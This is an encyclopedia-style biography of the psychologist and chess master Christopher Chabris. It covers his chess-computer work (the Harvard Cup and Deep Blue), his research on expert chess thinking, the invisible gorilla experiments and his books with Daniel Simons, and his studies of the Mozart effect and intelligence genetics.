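# Christopher Chabris: cognitive psychologist, chess master and science writer

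## Computers and chess at Harvard, 1986–2005

Christopher Chabris (born 1966) is an American cognitive psychologist and chess master who also writes about science for general readers. He is best known for the "invisible gorilla" experiment, run with Daniel Simons, on how people miss plainly visible things while attending to something else. He earned an A.B. in computer science in 1988 and a Ph.D. in psychology in 1999, both from Harvard. According to his own *Brief Biography*, he was also a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital, where he worked on brain imaging. He was a lecturer and research associate in Harvard's psychology department from 2002 to 2007 and taught at Union College in New York State from 2007 to 2017. He then moved to Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, where he is professor and director of decision sciences and co-directs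 the Behavioral Insights Team.

### Programming books and neural networks

His first books were about artificial intelligence, written for programmers. *Artificial Intelligence and Turbo Pascal* came out in 1987, while he was still an undergraduate, and *Artificial Intelligence and Turbo C* in 1989. They brought AI programming to inexpensive compilers for personal computers at a time when researchers mostly worked in specialized languages such as Lisp and Prolog. According to his *Selected Publications*, the first book was reprinted in Britain and India, the second was translated into Japanese, and a co-written guide to the Oracle database followed in 1990. He reportedly also spent five years as artificial intelligence program manager in Harvard's psychology department, though his own biographies don't mention it.

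At Harvard, Chabris worked on computer simulations of vision with Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist who studied mental imagery. Kosslyn held that the brain encodes the position of things in two ways. A categorical relation puts a position into a class, such as "above the shelf" or "left of the lamp". A coordinate relation is a distance, which a person needs to reach for a cup without knocking it over. Earlier experiments had suggested that the left hemisphere was better at categorical judgments and the right at coordinate ones. In 1992, Kosslyn, Chabris and two colleagues asked whether there was a computational reason for this split.

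They used small neural networks, programs in which layers of simple units pass weighted signals forward and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct. The networks had to locate a stimulus relative to a landmark, either by category (above or below) or by distance. When a network had to do one task of each type, it did better if separate groups of its middle-layer units handled the two. When both tasks involved distance, the undivided network did better, so the advantage of splitting came from the difference between the tasks.

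Large, overlapping receptive fields (the patches of the input to which each unit responds) helped with distance, while smaller fields with less overlap helped with above and below. This makes sense because several overlapping units responding to different degrees can locate a point quite exactly, while a few separate patches are enough to sort positions into classes. Kosslyn and his colleagues suggested that field size and overlap might underlie the difference between the hemispheres.

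Norman Cook and two colleagues objected in 1995 that a stimulus's absolute position in the input was correlated with its relation to the landmark, so on some trials the networks could answer from position alone without computing the relation. Chabris and Kosslyn replied first with arguments and then, in 1999, with new simulations run with David Baker. These used larger inputs, in which a stimulus at any of a wide range of locations was equally likely to be above or below the bar. The effect of receptive-field size remained, so the confound could not explain it. The models give a reason why a brain might divide the work this way, but only experiments on people can establish that it does.

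### The Harvard Cup

In 1989 Chabris co-founded the Harvard Cup, a team match between American grandmasters and chess programs. Grandmaster is the highest international title in chess, while Chabris is a master, a national title for strong tournament players. Every human played every computer once, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw. The computers' share of the points rose from 16 percent in 1989 (2.5 of 16, though accounts of that first event disagree on the score) to 25 percent in 1991 (4 of 16) and 28 percent in 1992 (7 of 25).

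The humans also won in 1993 and 1994. In December 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's preview of the sixth Cup, *Computers Move Closer To Checkmating Humans*, opened with the humans ahead five Cups to none. Chabris (1995) posted that year's results on Usenet, an early internet discussion network, in *Humans win Sixth Harvard Cup, 23.5-12.5*. The computers scored 12.5 points in 36 games, or 35 percent.

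The computers' share had roughly doubled in six years, but the number of games was small. In 1995 the computers won nine games, drew seven and lost twenty. If each game counts as an independent trial, the standard error on their share, the usual measure of chance variation, is about 7 percentage points. The rise since 1989 is a little under two standard errors of the difference, and the step from 28 to 35 percent could easily be luck.

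The field also changed from year to year. In 1994 six grandmasters played eight programs, and one program, WChess, went unbeaten with four wins and two draws, according to Down To Earth's *Checkmate* (1995). A year later WChess scored 1.5 out of 6. The three best programs in 1995 scored 9 points in 18 games, an even result against grandmasters, while the other three scored 3.5 in 18. Different entrants could have raised or lowered the programs' total considerably, and one Usenet reader complained that Chess Genius, which he considered the top-rated program, was missing.

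In 1995 each player had 25 minutes for the entire game, compared with two hours for forty moves in a world championship match. Gomboc and Schreiber (1995) criticized the conditions on Usenet. Gomboc wanted faster processors for the computers, while Schreiber argued that games this short already gave them too much of an advantage. Chabris's own later research supports Schreiber's argument. It found that grandmasters blunder about a third more often in rapid chess than in slow games, so the Cup probably overstated how well the programs would do in a serious tournament. Chabris insisted on competent people to make the computers' moves at the board. One of them, the statistician Mark Glickman, later co-wrote a study of men's and women's chess ratings with him.

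Chabris also collaborated with the grandmaster Patrick Wolff, who played for the humans in 1995. They and Timothy Hanke edited the *American Chess Journal*, a cross between a magazine and a paperback book. It won 24 awards from the Chess Journalists of America but lasted only three issues, which Clermont Chess Club's *back in saddle* (2018) dates to 1992, 1993 and 1995. Chabris's imprint, H3 Publications, also published two books on Kasparov's matches against Viswanathan Anand and Deep Blue. In 1997 Wolff and Chabris wrote a beginner's manual, *The Complete Idiot's Guide to Chess*.

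### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Joel Benjamin, joint top scorer in the 1995 Cup and undefeated in two earlier ones, was by then also working for IBM. The company had hired him after he beat one of its prototypes in a secret training match, and he helped prepare its new machine, Deep Blue, to play the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. In *The Last Human Champion*, an article for the magazine *Games* later that year, Chabris told the story of the match from both sides and used it to explain how computers choose a move.

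In the late 1940s, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saw two ways to program chess. In both, the program considers a move, the possible replies, the answers to those, and so on, then compares the positions at the end of each line. Selective search follows a few promising lines, as people do, while exhaustive search follows every legal line to some depth. Shannon thought the judgment that picks out promising moves would be hard to program. But he also expected exhaustive search to fail, because he estimated that there were about 10^120 possible 40-move games.

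Chabris puts the number of legal moves in an average position at 30 to 40. With 35 moves per position, looking *n* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining about 35^*n* positions, which is 1.5 million for four half-moves, 1.8 billion for six and 2.3 trillion for eight. Deep Blue examined about 100 million positions a second, or 18 billion in three minutes, so at three minutes a move it could look six half-moves ahead but not seven.

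Programs searched deeper than this using what Chabris calls clever mathematical tricks. The main one, alpha–beta pruning, stops examining a move once the program finds a reply that makes it worse than an alternative already examined, since the remaining replies can't affect the choice. At best, this cuts the number of positions to about its square root, which doubles the depth for the same work. The rest of the gain came from special hardware. Belle, a Bell Labs machine with custom chips, became the first computer master in 1983, and Deep Blue ran about 200 chess chips in parallel.

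Deep Blue won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at the full time limit. Kasparov called one of its pawn sacrifices "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won the second game, drew the next two, and offered a draw at move 23 of the fifth. Deep Blue rated its position as slightly worse, but its developers declined the offer because they saw the match as an experiment and wanted to learn more. Deep Blue lost that game. It also lost the sixth, in which its pieces were so boxed in that they could barely move, and Kasparov won the match 4–2.

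Chabris noted that in the fifth game the developers could seldom predict what the program would play, even though they could read every line of its code and trace every pathway in its chips. The final defeat also did not reveal any single piece of missing chess knowledge that the team could add. Chabris returned in a 2015 essay to the difficulty people have in foreseeing what machines will do.

Chabris rejected the assumption, common in debates over whether good chess takes intelligence, that intelligent thinking is human-style thinking. He argued that "computer-style thinking", which people tended to dismiss as brute force, was "an equally valid approach to many interesting problems", perhaps outside chess as well. As a claim about results, this had good evidence behind it, since a machine that searched in a way no person could had taken a game from the champion and was level with him after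 four. Kasparov went further and said that quantity had turned into quality, so that enough search produced something like understanding. The last two games weaken that view, because the machine's play showed no sign of understanding what its pieces were for. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch, 3.5–2.5.

### How chess masters think

Psychologists had also been arguing about the roles of search and judgment in human players. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, traces the argument to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found in 1946 that world-class players did not search many more moves than weaker experts but found good ones much sooner. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this by "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a master recognizes at a glance and associates with suitable moves. Dennis Holding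 answered in 1985 that a player's skill rests on search, general knowledge and the evaluation of positions, much as a computer's does.

In his 1999 dissertation, Chabris argued that researchers in the chunk tradition had ignored what top players report about their own thinking, overrated pattern recognition and neglected mental imagery. He called his alternative the "mental cartoons hypothesis". A cartoon of a chess position would keep its important features and leave the rest vague. In a later chapter on diagrams, he and Kosslyn similarly described visual thinking as working with sketchy, cartoon-like representations of the world.

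In one test, Chabris and two colleagues showed 24 masters famous positions, some of them altered. The masters were likely to have studied the originals years before. If a master's memory is simply a list of chunks, changes to more pieces should be easier to spot. But the masters noticed a change more often when it affected the meaning of the position, even if a meaningless change involved more pieces. They also remembered unimportant pieces, though less well. Chabris took this to support a hybrid theory that includes both chunks and meaning, a milder conclusion than the dissertation's criticism of its predecessors might suggest.

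In other experiments for the dissertation, Chabris compared masters with novices at visualizing moves, and the two groups differed substantially. He also compared the two halves of the brain, as he and Sarah Hamilton had done in a 1992 study of 16 chess masters. That study presented chess material to one side of the visual field, so that the opposite hemisphere received it first. The right hemisphere was better at dividing a position into its usual groups of pieces, while the left was better at grouping pieces in ways that broke the usual rules. In the dissertation, Chabris again found a right-hemisphere advantage for normal positions.

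In the experiment that caused a dispute, Chabris used a chess program to analyze 1,188 games between grandmasters and found that they made better decisions when they had more time to think ahead. In 2003 he and the psychologist Eliot Hearst published a similar analysis of games by 23 grandmasters who had played in the Monaco tournament between 1993 and 1998. At Monaco each pair of opponents met twice, once in ordinary rapid chess and once "blindfold", with only an empty board on a screen. Both games averaged under 30 seconds a move. For comparison, Chabris and Hearst used slow games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. Six years of Monaco yield 396 pairs of games, and three sets of 396 (rapid, blindfold and slow) make 1,188, so these are very likely the games in his dissertation.

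Chabris and Hearst generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's first choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The difference between slow and rapid games was statistically significant, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not, even though blindfold players have to hold much more in mind. Chabris and Hearst concluded that looking ahead matters more than the chunk theorists allowed, and that visualization might be the missing link between recognizing a pattern and choosing a move. They also considered the debate over which process dominates "currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless".

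Fernand Gobet, who had developed the chunk theory further with Simon, disagreed with nearly all of this except the numbers. He pointed out that Chase and Simon had never left out imagery; their paper was called "The mind's eye in chess". His own computer model, SEARCH, already combined recognition, search and imagery, and it made testable predictions. At grandmaster strength, for instance, the model generates 62 percent of its moves from "templates", large chunks that have grown into more flexible structures. He also objected that a program that counts blunders misses the small errors that decide most games at the top, and that the significance test wrongly assumed that moves are independent of each other.

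Gobet's main objection was that the effect was too small. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 percent more blunders. He argued that if their skill depended mainly on search, losing that much time should have harmed their play far more, so the data fit pattern recognition at least as well.

This last step is weaker than it looks, because search depth grows so slowly with time. If a player considers three moves at every turn, examining six times as many positions lets the player look between one and two half-moves further ahead. An exhaustive searcher with 35 moves at every turn gains only about half of one. Even a player who relied on search alone might therefore lose little in rapid chess, so a rise of a third in blunders does not favor either theory. Gobet conceded that without quantitative predictions, or figures for weaker players, nobody can tell whether the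 increase is large. Chabris and Hearst wrote a rebuttal in 2005, but neither it nor Gobet's reply appeared in a journal.

The blindfold result has held up less well than the result about time. In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) analyzed the Monaco games with Rybka 3, then the strongest chess program, and added games from the 2002 to 2007 tournaments.

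| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Slow | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, games of 1993–1998 | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, games of 1993–1998 | not analyzed | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, games of 2002–2007 | not analyzed | 5.84 | 8.42 |

On the original games they found no significant difference in blunders per game (p = .108) and presented this as agreement with Chabris and Hearst. But blindfold games were about three moves shorter, which leaves fewer chances to blunder, and the difference per move was significant (p = .035). In the later games the difference was significant on both measures. Grandmasters do seem to blunder more when they can't see the board, and the older program probably missed some of the extra blunders. Jeremic, himself a grandmaster, suspected that the gap had also widened because the World Chess Federation shortened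 the time limits in most tournaments after 2000 and the players got better at rapid chess.

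## Attention research and books with Daniel Simons, 1997–2026

Chabris was still working on his dissertation about chess masters when Daniel Simons, who studied how much of a scene people fail to see, joined the Harvard faculty in 1997. With students' help, he and Simons revived a 1970s experiment that appeared in textbooks but had influenced little research.

### Neisser's superimposed films

Ulric Neisser, one of the founders of cognitive psychology, wanted to know whether attention selects a region of space, like a spotlight, or particular objects. In 1975 he and Robert Becklen used a half-silvered mirror to superimpose two scenes, a hand-slapping game and three people passing a ball. Viewers pressed a button at every slap or every pass, and could easily follow one game while ignoring the other in the same place. Then the players did odd things, such as stopping to shake hands. Only one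 of 24 viewers mentioned the handshake unprompted, and half gave no sign of having seen any of the four odd events.

In the most famous version, viewers followed one of two superimposed basketball games, and after about 30 seconds a woman carrying an open umbrella walked across the screen. Only six of 28 viewers reported her, even when asked directly. People who watched without a task always saw her.

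The players in the films were transparent and seemed to pass through one another. In *The invisible gorilla*, a January 2026 interview in New Philosopher, Simons recalled that colleagues knew the result but blamed it on the strange video. Another team had filmed a live version in 1993, and only three of 20 ordinary viewers reported the woman, but the camera covered a whole basketball court, so she appeared very small. Nobody had compared transparent and solid versions of the same scene.

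### The gorilla experiment

Simons and Chabris (1999) made that comparison in *Gorillas in our midst*. They filmed four 75-second videos in which three players in white shirts and three in black passed basketballs. After about 45 seconds, either a tall woman with an umbrella or a shorter woman in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the game. For the transparent videos, they filmed the two teams and the woman separately and laid the films over one another. For the opaque videos, they filmed all seven people together, so the people could block one another from view.

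Observers followed either the white team or the black team. The easy task was to count all of that team's passes, and the hard task was to keep separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes. Four videos, two teams and two tasks made 16 combinations, and each observer did only one. Simons and Chabris tested 228 people, nearly all undergraduates, and dropped 36, mostly because they already knew about the effect, had lost count or had left incomplete records. That left 12 people for each combination. The table gives the percentage who noticed the intruder.

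| Video | Easy, white team | Easy, black team | Hard, white team | Hard, black team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, umbrella woman | 58 | 92 | 33 | 42 |
| Transparent, gorilla | 8 | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| Opaque, umbrella woman | 100 | 58 | 83 | 58 |
| Opaque, gorilla | 42 | 83 | 50 | 58 |

One observer changes the result in any of these conditions by eight percentage points, so the pooled figures are more reliable. Overall, 54 percent noticed the intruder. The skeptics were partly right about the transparent videos, since only 42 percent noticed the intruder in those, compared with 67 percent in the opaque ones. But a third of observers still missed a solid figure in the opaque videos.

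People also noticed the black gorilla more often when they followed the black team (58 percent) than when they followed the white team (27 percent). The choice of team made little difference to whether they noticed the umbrella woman, who wore pale colors unlike either team's. The hard task lowered noticing from 64 to 45 percent overall, but about three quarters of that drop came from the transparent videos, where noticing fell from 56 to 27 percent. In the opaque videos it fell from 71 to 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

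The result counts against the idea of attention as a spotlight because the intruder repeatedly crossed the path of the ball or of a player throwing or catching it. Observers had to watch those places to count passes, so they should have seen her if attending to a place were enough to see whatever is in it. Simons and Chabris concluded that people attend to objects and events rather than positions. This goes slightly beyond their data, because they never varied the intruder's distance from the game. In 2000, working with Steven Most and Brian Scholl, they varied distance in a computer task and found that location affected what people noticed but could not fully explain it.

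The video that later spread around the world was an extra one, separate from these four, in which the gorilla stops among the players, faces the camera and thumps its chest, spending nine seconds on screen. According to the 1999 paper, only 12 observers watched it, and six noticed the gorilla. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent, so the familiar claim that half of viewers miss the gorilla is based more on the main experiment. Simons and Chabris won a 2004 Ig Nobel Prize for the work, an award for research that makes people laugh, then think.

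### Red crosses and a staged fight

People counting the black team's passes in the 1999 experiment saw the gorilla more often, but the experiment could not show whether this was because the gorilla resembled the players they were watching or because it differed from those they were ignoring. In *How not to be Seen* (2001), Most, Simons, Chabris and three colleagues replaced the players with black and white shapes moving around a computer screen. The more an unexpected object resembled the shapes people were tracking, and the more it differed from those they were ignoring, the more likely they were to notice it. The researchers then sent a bright red cross across the display for five seconds. Nearly 30 percent of observers missed it, even though its color, shape and path were all unique.

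A criminal case prompted the move outdoors. In January 1995 Kenny Conley, a Boston police officer chasing a suspect on foot, ran past officers beating a plainclothes colleague they had mistaken for a suspect. Conley said he had not seen the beating, but a jury didn't believe him and convicted him of perjury and obstruction of justice. The courts later overturned the conviction because prosecutors had withheld evidence. Discover's *If You Can't Notice a Gorilla in Plain Sight* likens his focus on the suspect, whom he caught after nearly a mile, to an observer's focus on the passes.

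To test the comparison, Chabris, Simons and two colleagues had people run behind a confederate and count how often he touched his head, while three other confederates staged a fight near the route. The fight was noticed by 35 percent of the 20 people who ran at night and 56 percent of the 16 who ran by day. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, but many runners missed the fight even in daylight. A more demanding count lowered the rate of noticing significantly. The results make Conley's account believable but don't show that it was true. The runners were not police officers, and no experiment can exactly reproduce the original night.

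### Did they really not see it?

All these studies rely on what people report afterward. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe suggested in 1999 that observers might see the unexpected object and forget it at once, which he called inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris thought this unlikely. None of the 88 people who had missed the intruder remembered it when asked about it by name, and several refused to believe it had been there until they watched the video again. In an earlier study with Neisser's film, stopping the tape while the umbrella woman was halfway across the screen didn't help, and only 7 percent reported her. But Simons and Chabris conceded that a defender of the amnesia explanation can always claim the question came too late.

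A more recent challenge is that people with a faint impression of something odd may, out of caution, answer no when asked about it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) added trials with no unexpected object, so they could measure how well people detected the object separately from how readily they said yes. They found a general bias toward saying no. As a group, people who denied noticing anything could also guess the object's location, color and shape better than chance.

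Nartker and her colleagues argue that this undermines the use of inattentional blindness as evidence that awareness requires attention. Their argument holds only if better-than-chance guessing reflects some awareness. It might instead reflect unconscious processing, which Simons and Chabris had explicitly left open in 1999. A group average can also beat chance because a few members saw the object clearly but did not report it. An older forced-choice test with the basketball films also counts against the argument. Neisser and a colleague interrupted the action and asked viewers to choose between the umbrella woman and a boy with a soda can. After correction for guessing, 30 percent had noticed her, about the same as when experimenters simply asked.

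### Who notices

About half of viewers see the gorilla. Simons, working with Yifan Ding, Connor Hults and Brent Roberts but without Chabris, tested whether mental ability or personality predicts who notices unexpected things in *Do individual differences in cognitive ability or personality predict noticing in inattentional blindness tasks?*, published in *Royal Society Open Science* in June 2026. Neither does, according to Setionago (2026) in *Intelligence and personality traits do not predict inattentional blindness*. Setionago reports that a thousand people took tests of visual reasoning and working memory, and another thousand filled in questionnaires on personality, attention problems and perfectionism. All of them did three tasks in which something unexpected appeared, and between 39 and 66 percent noticed it, depending on the task.

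Personality was at best a weak predictor of noticing. The two cognitive measures had small associations with noticing, mostly in the easy conditions. Actu Alt Plus' *Gorille invisible* (2026) reports that the direction of these associations sometimes reversed between conditions.

How much the study shows about differences between people depends on how reliably its tasks measure them. Each task gives only one yes-or-no answer per person, because it no longer works once someone expects a surprise. Ruben Arslan, who reviewed the plan for the study, raised this problem in comments published with Frischkorn (2024), *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities*. An unreliable measure shrinks every correlation. In Arslan's simulation, a true correlation of about 0.3 between a trait and the tendency to notice came out as 0.07 on a single task when almost nine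 in ten people noticed. At the noticing rates Simons got, which were nearer half, the same model gives about 0.13. The study is good evidence that nobody can predict who will see the gorilla on a given occasion, but weaker evidence that there are no lasting differences in people's tendency to notice.

### *The Invisible Gorilla*

In their 2010 book, *The Invisible Gorilla*, Simons and Chabris argued that missing things is the smaller mistake. The larger one is believing that we would notice them, because that belief leads a driver to trust a quick glance, or a jury to assume that an officer who ran past a beating must have seen it. They described six such "everyday illusions":

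- attention: we think we notice more than we do;
- memory: we think our memories are more complete and accurate than they are;
- confidence: we overrate our own abilities and take other people's confidence as a sign of skill;
- knowledge: we think we understand things better than we do;
- cause: we infer causes from coincidence, sequence or a good story;
- potential: we think that we have large reserves of mental ability that a simple trick could release.

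Chabris and Simons drew part of their evidence on confidence from chess, where players have good information about their own skill. Tournament players have a numerical rating, updated from their results, which predicts their scores. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game. Chabris and Simons asked tournament players what their ratings ought to be. Three quarters thought they were underrated, and on average players put their true strength 99 points higher than their rating. That is equivalent to expecting 64 percent of the points against opponents with the same rating, although equally rated players must average 50 percent against each other.

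Improving players are underrated for a while because ratings lag behind results. Chabris, Simons and two colleagues checked for this in a much larger study, published in 2025. Its 3,388 players overestimated themselves by 89 rating points on average, and a year later only 11 percent of the overconfident ones had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The weakest players overestimated themselves the most, and the strongest judged themselves accurately.

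In 2011, Simons and Chabris published a representative telephone survey of Americans' beliefs about attention and memory. Sixty-three percent agreed that memory works like a video camera, 48 percent that memories are permanent, and 55 percent that hypnosis can improve memory. Eighty-three percent thought that amnesia makes people forget who they are, and 37 percent that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict a defendant. Experienced memory researchers overwhelmingly rejected such statements.

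In the survey, 78 percent agreed that unexpected objects generally grab attention, the belief most relevant to the gorilla experiment. This belief is also the hardest to call a mistake, because two thirds of the observers of the opaque videos noticed the intruder, and "generally" could fairly describe two thirds. Wording matters for the memory items too. Chris Brewin and colleagues argued in 2019 that people understand the comparison of memory to a video camera in different ways, and that many who accept it still regard memory as fallible.

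Teppo Felin, a management scholar, made a broader objection in a 2018 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Felin mainly criticized the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had used the gorilla to show that people can be blind to the obvious. Felin replied that nothing is obvious in itself, because a scene contains endless details, such as the players' hair colors or the letters on the wall, and which ones matter depends on the question being asked. Viewers told to count passes are doing well if they ignore everything else, Felin argued, so calling them blind compares them with an impossible observer who sees everything.

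Simons accepts most of this. In the New Philosopher interview, he called the ability to select and focus essential and said that people aware of everything around them would be "perpetually distracted by irrelevant stuff". He thinks the mistake is believing that we will notice anything important. Felin's objection therefore weakens the case for treating the experiment as proof of faulty perception, but it doesn't refute the book's main claim. People do miss objects that matter. In a 1989 flight simulator study, some pilots who were reading instruments projected onto the windshield failed to notice an aircraft blocking the runway.

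Knowing about the effect doesn't seem to make people good at spotting surprises in general. For a 2010 sequel, described in *But Did You See the Gorilla*, Simons made a new video for people who were expecting a gorilla. Everyone who knew the original video saw the gorilla, but only 17 percent of them noticed either of two other changes, a curtain turning a different color and a player leaving the game. Among people new to the gorilla, 29 percent noticed at least one of those changes. The groups were too small to show that knowing about the gorilla made people worse at noticing the other changes.

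### *Nobody's Fool*

Their second book, *Nobody's Fool* (2023), is about people who exploit these limits. Simons and Chabris describe four habits of thought that usually serve us well but that deceivers can use. We focus on the information in front of us and neglect what is missing. We predict what will happen and check less carefully when we get what we expected. We hold some assumptions so firmly that we no longer recognize them as assumptions. And we value efficiency, so we stop asking questions too early. They add four "hooks", features that make information attractive whether or not it is true: consistency, familiarity, precision and potency. Potency is the promise of a large effect from a small cause, as in psychology experiments that reportedly changed people's behavior by exposing them to a few words.

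They recommend countering the first habit with a "possibility grid", a table with four boxes. Suppose a psychic claims to have foreseen an earthquake. That claim fills only the box for events that were predicted and happened. A fair judgment also requires considering the predictions that failed, the earthquakes nobody predicted, and the times when there was neither a prediction nor an earthquake.

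Bernard Madoff's investment fraud shows how consistency works as a hook. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Such schemes usually promise quick riches, but Madoff's clients believed they were earning around 10 percent a year, with almost no bad months. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who tried for years to alert the US authorities, pointed out in 2005 that one large fund invested with Madoff had reported only seven monthly losses in fourteen and a half years.

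Ten percent a year is about 0.8 percent a month, while the monthly return on American shares typically varies by about 4 percentage points around its average. A fund with that average and that much variation would lose money in roughly two months out of five, or about 70 times in the same period. Madoff claimed to smooth his returns with options, contracts that limit losses, but these should have cost him much of the gain. Clients took the smoothness as a sign of safety, though it was the best evidence of fraud. Simons and Chabris advise people to look for noise, the irregularity that real results nearly always have, and be suspicious when it is missing.

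The possibility grid also exposes a weakness in the book, because most of its cases are deceptions that worked, at least for a time. To show that the habits and hooks cause people to be fooled, one would also need to know how often the same habits were at work when people saw through a fraud, and how often consistent or precise information was honest, like the steady returns on a savings account. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier had argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not especially gullible and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. If he is right, a collection of famous frauds makes deception look easier than it is.

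Simons and Chabris advise people to "accept less, check more", but they also regard trust as necessary for ordinary life and would save checking for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. On this view, it is reasonable to risk being fooled now and then over something small rather than investigate everyone.

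## Intelligence, genes, groups and medical decisions, 1998–2026

### The "Mozart effect"

In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that college students reasoned better about shapes and space just after listening to ten minutes of a Mozart sonata for two pianos. The researchers put the gain at 8 IQ points compared with relaxation instructions and 9 compared with silence. Many people took this to mean that Mozart makes you smarter. Governor Zell Miller of Georgia proposed sending every newborn home from the hospital with a classical music CD (Rauscher and Hinton, 2006).

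In 1999 Chabris, who had surveyed research on IQ for the magazine *Commentary* the year before, tested the claim with a meta-analysis, also in *Nature*. He pooled 16 studies and gave the larger ones more weight. To keep earlier tasks and music from affecting the scores, he used only the first task each person did. Across 20 comparisons of Mozart with silence, involving 714 people, the average gain was 0.09 standard deviations, or 1.4 IQ points. The Mozart listeners did very slightly worse on abstract reasoning. They gained 2.1 points on "spatial–temporal" tasks, such as imagining how a folded and cut sheet of paper will look when unfolded, but that gain could easily be due to chance (p = .26). Only one of the 20 comparisons was statistically significant by itself, about as many as chance alone would produce, and it came from Rauscher's own laboratory.

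People did score higher on spatial–temporal tasks after Mozart than after relaxation instructions, by 0.56 standard deviations. Chabris suggested that relaxing makes people less alert and lowers their scores, while music they enjoy makes them slightly more alert. In an earlier experiment, a Stephen King story had worked as well as Mozart for people who enjoyed it.

Rauscher replied that she had never claimed an effect on general intelligence, only on spatial–temporal tasks, and that Chabris had included irrelevant tests and left out comparisons with other composers. She also cited evidence that rats learned a maze faster after growing up with the sonata, which enjoyment of the music presumably does not explain. She argued that failed replications did not disprove the effect, just as a failure to get bread to rise does not disprove the effect of yeast. Her complaint about irrelevant tests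 applies to the overall average but not to the figure of 2.1 points, which Chabris calculated from spatial–temporal tasks alone.

Chabris's estimate may have been too low. Lois Hetland's meta-analysis in 2000 found an effect of 0.50 on spatial tasks, though it included unpublished experiments from Rauscher's laboratory. In 2010 Jakob Pietschnig and two colleagues found an effect of 0.37 for Mozart compared with silence, and nearly the same effect for other music. The similar result for other music fits Chabris's explanation better than the idea that Mozart's music has a special property.

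### Genes and general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman documented this in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores on a varied set of tests. In 2003 Jeremy Gray, Chabris and Todd Braver scanned the brains of 48 people during a difficult memory task. On the trials with the most distracting items, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more accurate and had more activity in several brain regions, including parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex that help control attention.

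In twin studies, genetic differences account for more than half of the variation in general intelligence. Researchers looking for the genes responsible at first picked "candidates" with a known role in the brain, compared the test scores of people who carried different versions, and published many positive results. Chabris, Hebert and colleagues (2011) checked 12 of these results in *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives*, which appeared in *Psychological Science* the following year. The table shows how many significant results they could expect if each variant explained 0.1 percent of the variation in intelligence.

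| Sample | People | Variants tested | Significant results expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Longitudinal Study | 5,571 | 12 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 1,759 | 10 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Swedish Twin Registry | 2,441 | 10 | 3.4 | 0 |

That makes 14.7 expected significant results in 32 tests, or 10.6 after a cautious allowance for relatives in the samples. If none of the variants had an effect, chance would produce 1.6. The one significant result, for a variant in the gene SSADH, had p = .04, and the same variant showed an association in the opposite direction in the Swedish sample. The Wisconsin data reproduced known genetic links to Alzheimer's disease and body weight, so faulty data can't explain the failure.

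One of the 12 probably does affect cognitive function, but only late in life. According to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, the e4 form of the gene APOE is reliably associated with slightly lower cognitive function at older ages. Chabris and his colleagues could test it only in Wisconsin, where people had taken the intelligence test in high school.

Small samples explain much of the problem. Eleven earlier studies of a variant in the gene BDNF had an average of 382 participants. A study of that size has only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.1 percent of the variation. If one in ten candidate variants has a real effect and researchers test 1,000 of them in studies of this size, they will detect about 10 of the 100 real ones. About 45 of the other 900 will pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so about four out of five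 positive results will be false. With 10,000 people per study, researchers would detect nearly 90 of the real ones and still get about 45 false positives.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. In a sample of 382 people, a variant reaches significance only if it appears to explain about 1 percent of the variation, which is ten times the true figure in this example. Nine of the 11 BDNF studies reported an association, when only about one should have found an effect of this size. Chabris and colleagues blamed sample size rather than errors in design or execution, but so many positive results also suggest that negative ones went unpublished.

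Genes still mattered. When the same team compared the overall genetic similarity of people in the Swedish sample with the similarity of their scores, common variants together accounted for 47 percent of the variation, so the influence had to be spread over a great many variants.

In 2000 the psychologist Eric Turkheimer summarized twin and adoption research in three "laws": genes affect all behavioral traits to some degree, growing up in the same family matters less than genes do, and a substantial part of the variation comes from neither genes nor family. In *The Fourth Law of Behavior Genetics* (2015), Chabris, Lee and colleagues added that a typical behavioral trait involves very many genetic variants, each explaining a very small part of the differences between people. They used "law" to mean a robust regularity that may have exceptions. Their main example was a variant associated with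 about one extra month of schooling per copy. It explained 0.02 percent of the variation in education, and researchers had needed data from 126,599 people to discover and first confirm it.

Turkheimer argued that effects this small are of little scientific use. Chabris and colleagues answered that a gene can be essential even if its common variants have little effect. When researchers silenced the zebrafish counterparts of genes with small effects on human blood platelets, the fish stopped making platelets. Researchers can also add up small effects into a "polygenic score". At the time, the score for education explained 2 to 3 percent of the variation, and Chabris and colleagues expected a score based on a sample of a million people to explain 15 percent.

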